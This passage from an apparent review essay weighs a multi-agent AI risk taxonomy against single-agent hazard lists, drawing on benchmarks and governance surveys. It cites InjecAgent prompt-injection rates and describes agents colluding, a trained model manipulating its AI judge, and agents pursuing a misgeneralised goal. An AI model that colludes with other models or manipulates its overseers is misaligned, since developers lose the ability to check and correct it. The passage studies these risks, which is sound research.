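Experiments give mixed evidence on the claim that agents will drift into bad behaviour whatever their safety training. In the companion study, a written ban on collusion had almost no effect, while fines greatly reduced the measured collusion. But in the simulated fisheries of Piatti and colleagues, groups lasted longer when the researchers asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, even though the payoffs had not changed.

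A likely explanation is that restraint in the fishery benefits the agents themselves over twelve months, whereas firms that obey a ban on collusion give up profit. If so, reminders and better reasoning can help with some conflicts, and sanctions matter most for collusion. Two simulations with different models are not enough to establish this.

### Citation and use

Many researchers cite the 2025 taxonomy, but far fewer organise their work around it. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks, published from April 2023 to March 2026, that test whether AI agents behave safely. Nine of them test risks that arise between agents. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 taxonomy's seven risk factors when they introduce multi-agent risks, but these risks make up only one of their ten categories. They mention collusion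 and miscoordination in that category but don't use conflict as a heading. If one compromised agent sends malicious instructions to another, they count it as prompt injection instead.

Li and colleagues rate benchmark coverage of multi-agent risks as high, but there is reason for some caution about that rating. One author assigned the ratings and three language models checked them for mistakes, but no second person rated the benchmarks independently. They also warn that counts of this kind often overstate how deeply benchmarks test a risk.

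*AgentCollabBench* (2026) draws more on the 2025 taxonomy but also criticises it. It credits the taxonomy with identifying miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and with drawing attention to information asymmetries and network effects. It objects that the taxonomy provides no way to measure how fast a false belief spreads or how far an instruction travels before agents forget it. The benchmark measures the decay of constraints, the loss of information, the spread of beliefs and the leaking of context between agents, which are much closer to the taxonomy's risk factors than to its failure modes.

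Researchers who study teams of language models seem to rely more on Cemri and colleagues' list of failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, uses that list to describe multi-agent coordination failures. *PARLEY* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration on puzzles, mentions the list alongside schemes by Bisconti and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, then builds its own from 1,621 failures in conversation records.

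The *PARLEY* researchers also changed the systems in ways that the observed failure patterns suggested, and the agents collaborated better afterwards. Hammond and colleagues did not attempt such a test for their categories. The result is good evidence that a classification can guide repairs, although *PARLEY* covers only failures that arise when agents try to help one another.

Research funding is a weaker sign of uptake. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the taxonomy and funds research on cooperation, so its use of the three terms in a funding call would be little evidence of wider acceptance. In a more independent example, the Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute to study agents that interact across organisations. The institute's report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, presents its own framework.

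Governments have shown limited interest in multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how much about 1,000 governance documents cover each of its 24 subdomains of AI risk. Multi-agent risks were among the five least-covered subdomains, along with AI welfare and environmental harm. Most of the documents were American, and many were only proposals. The initiative warns that its ratings show broad patterns at best.

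The International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises scientific evidence for policymakers, groups evidence of harm into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2026). Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are not categories at that level. A failure between agents could fall under any of the report's three categories, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately, a system broke down, or the damage spread through society.

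### The case for single-agent lists

A developer who wants to make a model safer this month will probably get more help from a single-agent list, because tests exist for several of the hazards on it. InjecAgent, for example, has 1,054 test cases that check whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPT-4, now an old model, was vulnerable in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attackers strengthened their prompts. A developer can train a model against such attacks and test it again. There are also standard training methods, such as human feedback for alignment and adversarial examples for robustness.

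Conflict has no similarly convenient solution. Contracts worked well in simulations, but somebody has to enforce them, and a developer cannot train a contract into one model. Many failures in today's agent teams may not need multi-agent research to fix. Only about 12% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted clearly required two agents to occur, and better individual agents might prevent most of the rest.

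However, the tests for single agents are less settled than they look. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four safety benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, on which 1 means perfect agreement and four random rankings would average 0.25. They found a value of 0.10. The tests still have value, because the benchmarks covered three different risks, and a model that refuses harmful requests may also follow hidden instructions. But no single ranking shows which model is safe.

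Hazards on well-known lists can also lack good tests. Robustness was on both the 2016 and 2021 lists, but Li and colleagues found that benchmarks for agents cover it less than any other category. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused to do anything could score well on them.

Some established training methods are themselves multi-agent systems. When people cannot check every answer, developers often use one model to judge another's answers. *Institutional AI* warns that the model in training can learn to manipulate its judge. Developers may treat this as a scalable oversight problem, but they still need to ask whether the two models could cooperate against them. The 2025 taxonomy's collusion category covers this risk, which is easy to miss in Amodei's example of a single cleaning robot.

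The hardest objection to Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy is that it sorts failures by whether agents' goals coincide, but nobody can read a language model's goals directly, and its instructions may be a poor guide to them. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which game-playing agents were trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it.

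Suppose two such agents worked as a team, and their designers had told both to collect the coin. If they missed it, they would have coordinated perfectly on reaching the right-hand end, but the designers would probably call the failure miscoordination because both agents had the same instructions. The designers might then spend months improving the agents' communication, which would not help them find the coin.

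Single-agent lists share this weakness. A researcher can't distinguish reward hacking from incompetence without some idea of what the system is trying to do. The delegation-game approach partly solves the problem by comparing each agent's behaviour with its instructions and with the other agents' behaviour. In the coin example, moving the coin would show that the agents had learned the wrong goal, and watching them run together would show that they had no trouble coordinating.

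Goals may also become easier to infer. *Institutional AI* cites a study in which larger models made more consistent choices between outcomes. But a model that answers a researcher's questions consistently may not pursue the same goals over a long task with other agents, which is the situation the taxonomy is meant for.

A direct comparison would help more than further argument. Researchers could give two teams of testers the same agents and the same budget, with one team using a single-agent list and the other using the 2025 taxonomy, and count the serious failures each team found before deployment. The experiment would need to include agents with different owners as well as groups of agents run by one company, because the petrol stations suggest that the two approaches differ most when the agents have different owners.
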